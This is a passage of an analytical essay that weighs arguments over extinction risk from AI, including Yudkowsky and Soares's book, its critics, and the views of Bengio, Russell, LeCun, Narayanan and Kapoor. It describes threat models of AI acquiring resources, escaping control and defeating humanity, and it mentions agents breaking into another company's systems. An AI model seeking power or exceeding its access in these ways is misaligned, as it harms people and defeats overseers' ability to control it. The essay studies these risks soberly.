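Some direct evidence supports the premise about control. A comment on the review *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a tiny neural network to find cheese in virtual mazes, always putting it near the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the network went past it to the corner. The network's behaviour in training had looked right, even though it hadn't learned what the researchers meant to teach it.

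The mismatch can happen, but the book's case that it will happen to a superintelligence, and badly, relies heavily on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread people's genes, yet it produced people who use contraception. The review's author, a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, complains that Yudkowsky and Soares mostly ignore how training differs from evolution. Developers can check what a system has learned, try it in unusual situations and change the training. For this reason, *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* compares training to breeding, since breeders, unlike nature, know what they are trying to produce.

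Harms accepts that human foresight is an important difference and sees some hope in it. But he doubts companies are using it well, and he thinks AI will encounter inventions nobody prepared it for, just as evolution had not prepared people for the condom. One of his examples is a digital copy of a human mind that has altered itself to want only to do accounting. An AI would not have learned in training how to treat such a being.

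Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss these differences, in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, and believe they make matters worse. Natural selection had to fit the plan for a whole brain into a genome of about 750 megabytes. They argue that making people who truly cared about their friends took less information than specifying how to fake it in every situation. Training can store a huge number of conversational patterns, so it has less need of that shortcut. They acknowledge that biologists are still guessing at how human friendship evolved, and they advise readers to use biological analogies with care. Evolution is evidence that a selection process can miss its target, but we can't infer from it how often training will.

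The argument from instrumental convergence relies least on analogy. Any goal that takes time and computing power becomes harder to reach if a system loses either. Harms adds that training may teach this directly, since a system that runs out of resources halfway through a task is more likely to fail and be penalised. The argument is weakest on how far the tendency goes. Bentham's Bulldog argues that catastrophe seems to require goals without any limit, and sees no reason to expect them by default. A system that aimed to book one flight and then stop would have little reason to acquire vast resources. Harms thinks limited systems of that kind may be possible, and works on building them, but expects companies to prefer the most effective agents they can get. Researchers can look for signs of power-seeking in current models, but a weak system may behave differently from a strong one.

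No one can safely test whether a superintelligence would prevail, so both sides argue from history. Bentham's Bulldog observes that John von Neumann, perhaps the cleverest person who ever lived, could not have taken over the world, and that conquering civilisations had large armies as well as clever people. Harms replies that conquest has always needed money, teamwork and labour, and that AI could acquire all three. Software can copy itself in moments, work anywhere in the world and operate machines.

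Yudkowsky defends the premise that there may be no second attempt in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. He uses the example of Viking 1, a NASA lander on Mars. In 1982, NASA sent it a software update to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the program that pointed the antenna, so the lander could not receive a fix. Yudkowsky thinks plans to correct a superintelligence after its launch could fail in the same way, because a mistake could destroy the means of correcting it.

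He answers people who say that humanity will get many tries with the example of France before the Second World War. From 1929, France built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along much of its border. It left a gap at the Ardennes forest because its generals expected an army to need three days to a week to get through. Germany got through faster, and France fell. The country had only one chance to survive the war, even though its soldiers had many chances to win individual battles.

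Critics accept that some failures would be final, but dispute that people must face them unprepared. A comment on *Irretrievability* quotes Paul Christiano's complaint that Yudkowsky confuses having to succeed on the first critical try with being unable to learn anything from earlier experiments. Another critic, commenting on MIRI's essay *The Problem*, says that its argument assumes very fast progress and lacks important steps without that assumption. The space examples are also less bleak than they sound, since Viking 1 had worked on Mars for six years before the update ended contact with it. Yudkowsky answers that NASA understood its machines far better, and took far more care, than AI companies do. That makes failure more likely, but nobody can estimate by how much from the examples of two spacecraft and a war.

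### Multiplying the steps

Even a person who finds every premise likely may doubt the conclusion. Suppose a catastrophe requires five things to go wrong, and each has an 80 percent chance if the ones before it have gone wrong. The chance that all five do is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33, or 33 percent

Someone who is 90 percent sure of each of the five steps can be only 59 percent sure of the catastrophe. To be 99 percent sure of it, they would need to be about 99.8 percent sure of each step on average.

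Bentham's Bulldog uses this method to reach a far lower figure than Yudkowsky's. He lists five things that could prevent an AI from killing or disempowering everyone, and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have failed.

| What might prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does | Risk remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training gives them acceptable goals | 70% | 27% |
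| Researchers find better methods of alignment in time | 70% | 8.1% |
| AI causes alarming near misses and people shut it down | 60% | 3.2% |
| Superintelligence turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

Yudkowsky had attacked this style of reasoning years earlier, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50 percent chance and arrived at about 2 percent overall. Trump passed the first four. Silver's figures then gave him a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets implied 74 percent. Trump's early wins were evidence that Silver had misjudged the contest, so a forecaster who assumed those wins in advance should have given the later stages higher chances.

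According to Yudkowsky, people who estimate a risk by multiplying the probabilities of its stages tend to make three mistakes. They fail to imagine how different the world would look if the early stages had already happened. They overlook other ways of reaching the same result. And they prefer to give each stage a moderate probability, so a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

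Harms finds all three in the table above. If ordinary training has failed to give AI acceptable goals, alignment is harder than Bentham's Bulldog expected, and the chance that researchers solve it in time should be lower. Yet some of his reasons for optimism about new methods are the same ones he gave for ordinary training. Harms suggests merging the two rows, which together give a 91 percent chance of solving alignment. Someone who found that too confident and lowered it to 70 percent, leaving everything else unchanged, would raise the total risk from 2.6 percent to 8.6 percent.

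That is a good objection to the numbers, but multiplying them is not itself a fallacy. It is always correct if each probability takes account of everything before it. One reply to Yudkowsky's post quotes a veteran of the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that its top forecasters used this method all the time. Arbital's later article *Multiple stage fallacy* more cautiously calls it a "purported" fallacy.

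### Many routes to the same end

A chain of five steps covers only one way for things to go wrong. Harms mentions others: people could use an obedient AI to commit an atrocity, a single rogue system could hold the world to ransom even if most systems were safe, or machines that outcompete humanity could slowly displace it. The total risk is the sum of the risks from all the routes, counting each future only once.

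Suppose the five-step route has a 33 percent chance. Two others, misuse and gradual displacement, each have a 20 percent chance if nothing has gone wrong before them. Misuse then adds 20 percent of the remaining 67, which is 13, and gradual displacement adds 20 percent of the remaining 54, which is 11:

33 + 13 + 11 = 57 percent

On this view, survival requires a series of successes. Harms disputes the fourth row of Bentham's Bulldog's table using the table's own method of multiplying probabilities. For a near miss to save humanity, an AI has to do something frightening, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and ban the technology more or less permanently. If each of these five steps has an 80 percent chance, the chance of all five is 33 percent, well below the 60 percent in the table.

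One of Harms's readers objected that this gets the logic backwards, because if a catastrophe requires several things to go wrong, one going right is enough to prevent it. Harms and the reader can both be correct, since they are describing different lists. The important question is whether the items on a list are really necessary. To show how easily a list can mislead, Harms splits the next century into years. A seemingly reassuring 99 percent chance of surviving each year implies a 63 percent chance of extinction within a hundred years. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns that people can exaggerate a risk by listing many routes to it, just as they can understate it by listing many required steps.

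The extra routes also support Yudkowsky and Soares less than they first appear to. Bentham's Bulldog already gives about 8 percent to AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways, which would bring his total to between 10 and 11 percent if none of the cases overlap. That is a good reason to worry more about AI, but not to think that a superintelligence would turn on humanity by itself, as the book's argument requires.

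### Where the confidence comes from

Several reviewers agree that AGI is dangerous but not that disaster is certain. Jakub Kraus wrote in Lawfare in December 2025 that the book's thesis "remains unproven". He thinks it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman system, none of which the book settles. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander recalls asking MIRI what it offered that other AI safety groups did not. It answered "moral clarity", in a field where most people, including Alexander, are uncertain. Bentham's Bulldog reports that Alexander puts the risk at about one in three.

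Bentham's Bulldog thinks the authors often tell a story in which everyone dies and then treat the ending as settled, when a story can only show that something is possible. A reader who commented on Harms's reply had hoped the book would explain why Yudkowsky is so much more certain than other researchers who have also failed to find a solution. This reader had once asked Yudkowsky this at a conference and got an answer about rockets that didn't help. Another commenter suggested that the other researchers are wrong to hope that something unforeseen will turn up.

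Harms replies that the book argues for the claim that everyone would die, not for a particular level of confidence in it. He says its authors are pessimistic because they spent many years looking for solutions and found none, and that no short book for the general public could convey that experience. He thinks a non-expert who finishes the book as pessimistic as its authors has made a mistake.

This defence of the book is reasonable, but it considerably weakens the claim to knowledge. Years of failure might mean that the problem is close to impossible, or that MIRI looked in the wrong places, and an outsider cannot tell which. Nor can outsiders simply trust the authors' judgement. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that Yudkowsky's record of forecasting technology is mixed at best. A competent doubter can inspect the four premises and should accept that they make extinction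 a serious possibility. The step from there to near certainty is an informed hunch, because it rests on experience that the doubter has no way to check.

The difference affects what people should do. Bentham's Bulldog compares even his own estimate of 2.6 percent to putting the whole world in a car with a ten-year-old at the wheel, and he wants much more work on alignment. He worries that readers who believe doom is nearly certain will see a ban as the only thing worth trying. Harms, who does alignment research, answers that MIRI wants a ban mainly to give that research time to catch up.

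## The view that uncertainty is reason enough for caution

Other researchers want strong action on AI but are less confident than Yudkowsky about what will happen without it. They say that nobody knows how to keep control of an AI more capable than people, and that this is reason enough to be careful when everyone's life is at stake.

Many AI experts signed a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy group, published on 30 May 2023. It said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories, and noted that no leaders of Meta had signed. The statement gave no probability, date or policy, so people whose estimates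 of the risk differed a hundredfold could all sign it.

### What Bengio and Russell argue

Bengio gives the fullest version of the argument in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He argues that nobody can yet make a superintelligence behave as its developers intend, and that sceptics cannot describe a reliable way to control even current systems. He does not claim that a superintelligence would turn on humanity, but since a mistake could be fatal, he thinks people should have very strong evidence before they conclude that there is nothing to worry about.

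Bengio applies the same reasoning to timing. Before ChatGPT, he and most other AI researchers thought AI with similar abilities was decades away. He now takes seriously the possibilities that AGI is close and that progress will stall. Laws and treaties take years to put in place, so a government that waits until AGI is obviously near may run out of time.

He trusts the 5 percent median from the AI Impacts survey "to some extent", much as he would trust economists' long-term predictions, but would not base policy on it alone. He puts more weight on arguments without numbers, such as the argument that a superintelligence could acquire dangerous goals in several ways, the simplest being that a person gives it some.

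Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, told the US Senate in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) that developers should have to show regulators that a system is safe before they release it, as the makers of aircraft and medicines do. He admitted that "safe" is too vague a requirement. As a start, he proposed that developers prove their systems will not do plainly unacceptable things, such as copying themselves, breaking into other computers or revealing military secrets.

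By February 2026 Russell's language was blunter. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, quotes him accusing governments of "a total dereliction of duty" for letting companies gamble with everyone's lives. He believes the heads of the main AI companies would all like to stop racing, but that any who stopped alone would lose to competitors and be out of a job.

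Russell also wants governments to set numerical limits on risk. The columnist Koch reports that Russell compares AI with nuclear power, where society accepts about a one-in-a-million chance of a meltdown each year. For extinction, people might accept one in 100 million. Some company heads acknowledge a risk closer to one in ten, which is ten million times higher. The comparison is loose because they were not giving annual figures, but the gap is too large to be explained by the difference in period.

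### Acting early or acting late

Bengio also chairs an international panel of scientists that reviews AI risks for governments. The panel's 2026 review describes experts as divided over whether people could lose control of AI. Some think it implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention because the results could be so severe. The panel says they disagree because they expect different things about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will use them.

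It calls the resulting problem for governments the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early, on weak evidence, may adopt ineffective or harmful rules that are hard to remove. If it waits for strong evidence, it may not get any until a disaster happens. According to NDTV, one company head privately told Russell that the best case would be an accident on the scale of Chernobyl, because it would make governments regulate.

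Better tests would ease the dilemma, but today's tests are hard to interpret. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) graded the available studies and found only weak support for the idea that current or near-term systems could escape human control. It attributed this to immature tests and warned against concluding that the risk is low. That warning is fair, because failing to find a danger is reassuring only if the test would have detected it. But it would be equally wrong to treat the weak evidence as a sign of danger.

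A government can act on partial evidence. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) suggests that regulators respond to interim results. If testers trying to make a system misbehave find a dangerous ability halfway through their work, regulators could tighten safety standards then, without waiting for a study to establish the exact probability of harm.

Supporters of early action also point to climate change. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that small island states asked for precautions in the 1990s, when the science was less settled than it is now. The islands were right, but a single case cannot show how often early warnings turn out to be correct.

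### When a policy is worth its cost

A simple formula shows how much anyone needs to know about the risk before acting. Suppose a catastrophe has probability p if a government does nothing new, and would cause a loss L. A policy costs C and removes a share r of the risk. On average, the policy prevents a loss of p × r × L, so it is worth adopting when that is greater than C. Dividing both sides by rL gives:

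p > C / (rL)

The right-hand side is the policy's threshold. People should support the policy if their estimate of p is above the threshold and oppose the policy if it is below.

The table applies the formula to three imaginary policies, using numbers invented for illustration. The loss is set at 100 years of the world's income. The last two columns show the choices of someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent and someone who puts it at 20 percent.

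| Policy | Cost | Share of risk removed | Threshold | At 0.1% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and monitoring | 0.5% of one year's income | 10% | 0.05% | Support | Support |
| Long worldwide pause | Two years' income | 50% | 4% | Oppose | Support |
| Ban that few countries obey | Two years' income | 5% | 40% | Oppose | Oppose |

These two people's estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 200, but they should disagree about only one of the three policies, the pause. By the first person's estimate, it costs forty times what it saves, and by the second's, it saves five times what it costs. They could agree on the other two policies without discussing the risk, because both estimates fall on the same side of each policy's threshold. For the same reason, people who put the risk at 5 and 50 percent should agree about this pause.

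Yudkowsky and Soares say that even a 5 percent risk would justify shutting down the field. The formula shows that this is a claim about the threshold for a shutdown. Someone who agreed that the risk was 5 percent could still object that a shutdown would sacrifice too much or that some countries would ignore it.

People can easily put the wrong p into the formula. Christiano's 15 percent for AI takeover already allows for efforts to prevent it. The 50 percent he gave for a world without those efforts is the relevant figure for deciding whether to make them. People whose estimates are low because they expect governments to take precautions cannot use those estimates to show that precautions are unnecessary.

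The exact estimate matters more when a government is choosing how much to do. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Jones calculates the best level of US spending on AI safety. Jones starts from the value of about $10 million that US agencies place on a life when they judge safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual output per head.

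Jones then considers the possibility that money may not reduce the risk much. In his main case, the risk is 1 percent over a decade, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending an entire year's national output would achieve half of that reduction. The best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for the decade. If the risk is 0.5 percent, the figure falls to 8.3 percent. Two people who agree that the spending is worthwhile could therefore still want very different budgets.

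The figures for effectiveness are assumptions, since nobody has measured how much safety a given amount of money buys. Jones tries a wide range of them and finds that spending at least 1 percent of output a year is usually justified. The exceptions are mostly cases where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

### How large a loss to count

A very large loss can make almost any policy to prevent it look worthwhile. As the loss L grows, the probability needed to justify a policy shrinks towards zero, so if extinction is infinitely bad, even the faintest chance of it would outweigh everything else. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise this objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* and compare the reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the punishment for wrongly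 doubting would be infinite.

Bengio replies that the case for caution differs from Pascal's wager because a 5 percent probability is far from tiny and nobody has to treat the loss as infinite. The point about the loss is stronger, because the 5 percent figure is a survey median, and Narayanan and Kapoor think such figures are guesses.

In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley keep the estimated loss from a catastrophe finite by leaving out future generations. Longtermists argue for preventing catastrophes partly because so many people could live in the future. Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments cannot rely on this argument, because it would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Jones's calculation also leaves out future generations.

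If only present lives count, a small risk justifies only limited spending. Valuing a life at $10 million and taking LeCun's upper limit of 0.01 percent, removing the whole risk is worth $1,000 per American, and a policy that removes a tenth of it is worth $100. But some members of the public put the risk at 1 in 15 million, and on their estimate the same policy is worth about 7 cents. LeCun could consistently support a modest safety programme, but people with the lower estimate probably shouldn't pay for one.

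This answers the worry about infinite losses but not the worry that the probabilities are guesses. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that with billions of lives at stake, even a 1 percent risk could justify stopping AI development, so a government should not act on that figure unless someone can explain where it came from. They note that governments do not worry much about alien invasions. The comparison is not quite fair, because nobody is trying to bring aliens to Earth, while analysts cited by Bove expected American companies to invest more than $600 billion in AI in 2026. But that investment is only a reason to take the possibility of powerful AI seriously, and is little evidence of whether such AI would be deadly.

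### Whether doubt favours restriction

Doubt makes no difference to the formula by itself. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0 or 10 percent should act just like someone who is sure that it is 5. But doubt can change the average, and it raises low estimates much more than it lowers high ones. Suppose the person at 0.1 percent admits a one-in-ten chance that the right figure is 20. Their estimate becomes:

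(0.9 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 20) = 2.09 percent

Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent, but gives a one-in-ten chance that an estimate of 20 percent is right, would raise their own estimate to about 2 percent, which is about twenty times what it was. Someone at 20 percent who gives the low estimate the same chance would fall only to about 18 percent. Humility therefore tends to favour caution, provided that the high estimate deserves a one-in-ten chance of being right. If the person at 0.1 percent gave it one chance in a thousand, they would move only to 0.12 percent.

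Under some safety rules, uncertainty about a system's risk counts against the system. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes two ways for developers to judge how much an AI would help someone cause harm. They can check whether the average estimate falls below the limit, or whether the top of the plausible range does. If the limit were 10, a system with an average of 6 and a range from 2 to 14 would pass the first test and fail the second. The second test gives developers a reason to measure more precisely, but it may also block a harmless system that is difficult to measure.

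Another reason for caution is that extinction is permanent, whereas a government can end a pause on AI if it learns that AI was safe. Waiting is also more valuable if researchers use the time well. Bengio told the Canadian committee that governments should invest in seeing "through this fog better", according to openparliament.ca.

Delay also does permanent harm. Bengio is willing to "find the cure for cancer a bit later" in return for safety, but some people would die waiting for it. In earlier work, Jones found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces death rates. An extension of that work, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, finds a weaker case for accepting high risks when society can pause to work on safety or grow richer without advanced AI.

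A policy's effect on the risk of catastrophe is at least as uncertain as the risk itself, and the policy could make a catastrophe more likely. For example, restrictions might drive AGI development to less careful companies or countries. A policy that increases the risk is not worth adopting however high or low the risk already is, and it does more damage when the risk is higher.

Suppose the pause in the table has a 60 percent chance of removing half of the risk and a 40 percent chance of increasing it by a quarter. On average it removes 20 percent of the risk:

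(0.6 × 50) − (0.4 × 25) = 20 percent

The threshold rises from 4 to 10 percent, so a person who puts the risk at 5 percent should switch from supporting the pause to opposing it without changing their mind about AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. A commenter on their essay asked how they could be confident of that if forecasts about existential risk are so unreliable. The objection is sound, though the commenter accepted that it does not prove restrictions would help either. But the effect of restrictions may be easier to investigate than the probability of catastrophe. Researchers can study whether companies move abroad to avoid a rule, or whether inspectors find faults that developers missed, long before anyone learns whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

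Some measures are worthwhile on almost any estimate of existential risk because they also prevent ordinary harms. If a rule requiring companies to report serious accidents prevents losses from fraud and broken software that exceed its cost, then its net cost, C, is below zero and the rule is worthwhile even if p is zero. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that would help even if the existential risk were negligible. The resilience measures favoured by people who see AI as a normal technology appeal for the same reason.

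A pause, a ban, or limits on sharing AI models give up large benefits, so they are hard to justify without a high estimate of the risk. Russell's demand for proof of safety amounts to a pause if nobody can supply the proof, though it sounds more like routine regulation. Measures that make sense at every estimate, such as reporting rules, may be too weak if the risk is high. If the risk is 20 percent and a reporting rule removes a hundredth of it, 19.8 percent remains.

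### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines what happens when neither side can prove its case. Bengio puts it on people who say there is nothing to worry about, because if they are wrong there may be no chance to correct the mistake. Russell puts it on developers, because they create the danger and know more about their systems than anyone else does.

This approach has some support in international environmental law, where the precautionary principle allows governments to act against "threats of serious or irreversible damage" before the science is conclusive. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that the alarm among leading AI experts already meets that condition. According to *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, governments applying the principle often require people to show that a risky activity is safe before they begin it.

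Narayanan and Kapoor argue that anyone who wants to restrict AI must justify the restriction. In their view, a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. For example, a company that builds its products on freely available AI models could fairly ask for a better reason than a forecaster's guess before giving up those models. They examine why estimates of the risk might be too high but not why they might be too low, since nobody is using low estimates to justify restrictions.

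Russell's image of Russian roulette suggests the reply that, if AI is dangerous, developers are imposing a risk on billions of people who never agreed to it and could reasonably object. Bengio compares AI companies to the makers of thalidomide, a drug that caused terrible side effects, because the companies would profit while everyone else bore the risk. How well this reply works depends on how real the danger is, and so on p.

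Either standard would largely settle the matter in advance. Drug companies can test a medicine on volunteers, and nuclear engineers can work out the odds of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps and valves. AI developers have no comparable way to rule out extinction, so Russell's rule would keep the most powerful systems off the market for now. He accepts this and calls further progress towards AGI at current levels of safety "an unacceptable risk". Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can justify the risk estimates behind major restrictions, so their rule would block those restrictions for just as long.

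A government could instead ask for more proof when a policy would cost more or be harder to reverse. A plausible danger would then be enough to justify a duty to report accidents, but a worldwide ban would need strong evidence that the danger was real and that the ban would reduce it. Courts similarly award compensation when a claim is more likely true than not, but require proof of guilt beyond reasonable doubt before sending anyone to prison.

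## The view that the risk is small or too speculative

The case for caution assumes that the danger is at least plausible. Plenty of well-informed people think it isn't, or that nobody has given a good reason to believe it is, but their arguments differ. LeCun expects that present methods will never produce the feared systems, and that engineers will be able to control the ones that other methods eventually produce. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may become very powerful, but think that people and institutions will adopt it slowly and stay in charge of it. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that there is too little evidence for the runaway growth in ability that many warnings assume. These views don't depend on each other, so evidence against one may not weaken the other two.

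Critics often add that talk of extinction is a distraction. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, worry that it may prevent people from dealing with the harm AI does to society today. Oimann, Chomanski and Prunkl (2025) note that scholars have criticized the existential-risk view particularly in the popular media. The complaint may be fair, but it concerns priorities and is not evidence about how large the risk is.

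### LeCun's case

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next piece of a text. LeCun thinks text contains too little information about how the physical world behaves. Cats and toddlers learn this by watching and touching things, and he thinks a system without this knowledge cannot plan reliably. If he is right, enlarging language models will not produce human-level AI, which needs a design that nobody has built. In May 2024, a departing head of alignment at OpenAI warned that people urgently needed to learn how to control AI much smarter than themselves. LeCun replied that the field first needed "a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat".

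Many researchers share LeCun's doubts about present methods. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 percent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

LeCun is also optimistic about controlling AI. He compares worrying about its safety today to demanding a way to make transatlantic jets safe in 1925, when nobody could have solved that problem before inventing the jet engine. He proposes AI that searches for actions that satisfy a set of objectives, including safety rules, so that it could not choose an action that broke the rules. He sees no reason for such a system to want power, because the human urge to dominate came from evolution and engineers don't have to copy it.

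Some of LeCun's predictions about language models have failed. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly the following year. The remark about the house cat is also less convincing now. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude had written 80 percent of the code the company added to its software, according to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026). Cats may still understand the physical world better, but a system can do a great deal of harm with software alone.

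The claim that scaling is not enough has held up better, partly because it is hard to refute. Besides being scaled up, today's systems are trained on tasks with checkable answers, use software tools and work in teams, so anyone who doubts scaling can credit their success to these additions. This also makes the claim less reassuring, because the 76 percent could be right about scaling and companies could still reach AGI by scaling language models and adding a few things.

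The prediction about control has the least support, and progress in AI's abilities does not test it. LeCun's safe design doesn't exist yet, so nobody can inspect it. Its rules would have to specify what counts as harm, and a system might follow them to the letter without doing what its developers meant. LeCun may be right that OpenAI could have prevented its agents from breaking into Hugging Face, but OpenAI did not do so. Aircraft became safe over decades as engineers studied crashes, and Yudkowsky objects that people may not be able to study an AI disaster afterward.

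Good control would not remove every danger either. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that many people mistakenly dismiss the whole risk because they find a rogue superintelligence implausible. In Nielsen's view, the basic problem is the power such a system would confer, which would make dangerous technologies easier to create. For example, a perfectly obedient AI would help someone who wanted to start a pandemic.

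LeCun's expertise makes his view a valuable, informed hunch, but an estimate of less than 0.01 percent needs much more support than a hunch can give. He expects human-level AI to arrive eventually, so nearly all of his confidence has to rest on the belief that people will be able to control it.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can keep control of, and they expect it to change society over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not mean unimportant.

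"AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of new methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products. A company might invent a model that reads X-rays better than any doctor, but someone still has to turn it into a product that works with a hospital's records, and the hospital has to test it, train its staff and decide who is liable for mistakes. A better model speeds up only some of this. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not safely test them on busier roads until the cars had improved on quieter ones. One widely used tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests, then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

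This process also gives people many chances to keep control. In passages reproduced on the web annotation service Hypothesis, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system would have to perform reliably in minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones. An AI that took every command too literally would fail at that stage. They regard deception by AI as "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. They would also rely on defences outside the model, such as monitoring, auditing and giving it access only to what it needs.

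They describe this as the median outcome and give no probabilities, so their view allows for a higher risk of disaster than the word "normal" suggests. If AI turned out normal in 85 of 100 possible futures and catastrophic in the other 15, they would be right about the median, but the risk of catastrophe would be 15 percent.

They do call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss. By this they mean that further research might show the true risk to be zero, as further observations did for the asteroid 2024 YR4. But astronomers did not ignore that asteroid while its chance of impact was above 1 percent. The AI Futures Project, which expects much faster progress, makes a similar point in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, arguing that people who are very unsure about a danger should not act as if they were certain of safety.

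The group also thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor study the wrong adopters. Hospitals were slow to buy prediction tools, but 76 percent of doctors in one study had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found a similar pattern across the economy, with 40 percent of American employees using AI at work, up from 20 percent two years earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor had already answered that wide use can be shallow. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it took up at most 3.5 percent of working hours. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) likewise contrasts the two months ChatGPT took to reach 100 million users with the decades earlier technologies took to transform economies.

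Both sides are right about adoption, but a catastrophe might not depend on how widely people use AI. The AI Futures Project is most concerned with the use of AI by governments, armies and the AI companies themselves, and few rules slow those companies down. Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their analysis. Hugging Face had not adopted OpenAI's agents when those agents broke into its systems, so caution about adopting them could not have protected it.

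Narayanan and Kapoor also made a testable prediction in 2025. They wrote that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because humans are already close to the limit in both. The AI Futures Project replied that this was like clocking the fastest human sprinter at 25 miles per hour and concluding that nothing could go faster. Another problem is that their reason applies to persuasion in general, while the prediction covers only persuading people to act against their own interests. If an AI raised far more money for charity than professional fundraisers could, the prediction would still hold as worded, because giving to charity is not clearly against a donor's interests. But the claim that humans are already close to the limit of persuasion would look much weaker.

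### What changed in November 2026

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position and announced a new research organization, STABL, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. Their concessions are easy to exaggerate. For example, they call AI "transformative", but Narayanan and Kapoor had used the same word for electricity in 2025.

The bigger change concerns AI that improves AI. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor expected automation to gradually play a larger part in AI research, and they rejected scenarios of a sudden takeoff. Now they and Bommasani expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously enough to plan regular tests that might give early warning of it. Their tone about institutions has also changed. In the earlier essay, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that keeping control of AI did not require "drastic policy interventions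 or technical breakthroughs". In the new one, the three write that adapting to AI will require "dramatic institutional change". Both statements can be true because control and adaptation are different goals, but adaptation would require much more from governments.

Kapoor and colleagues still claim that human and organizational change will set the pace. They still prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it, and they treat alignment as only one defence among several. They criticize people who use slow adoption to protect the status quo, citing resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are now safer than human drivers.

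They also doubt that AI can yet do research by itself. Models have improved rapidly at tasks whose answers a computer can check, but Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between these tasks and open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected all of them.

Even success at such tests would not refute the main thesis. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had already said that the thesis would hold even if AI learned to improve itself, because many limits on its power lie outside the system. A model that quickly redesigned itself would still have to wait for a clinical trial to finish. The history of electricity and other technologies supports this argument well, and readers can check that history. But those technologies could not look for ways around the limits, so applying their history to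 an AI that might do so is a hunch.

### Doubts about an intelligence explosion

Many of the most alarming forecasts depend on the idea of an "intelligence explosion", which the mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965. He argued that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one.

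In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and asks how fast it would have to improve after that. If its intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold. In a model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, intelligence instead doubles in seven and a half months, grows a thousandfold within 18 months, and then approaches infinity. A well-known 1960 model that applied the same kind of curve to the human population, now about eight billion, predicted that it would become infinite in 2026.

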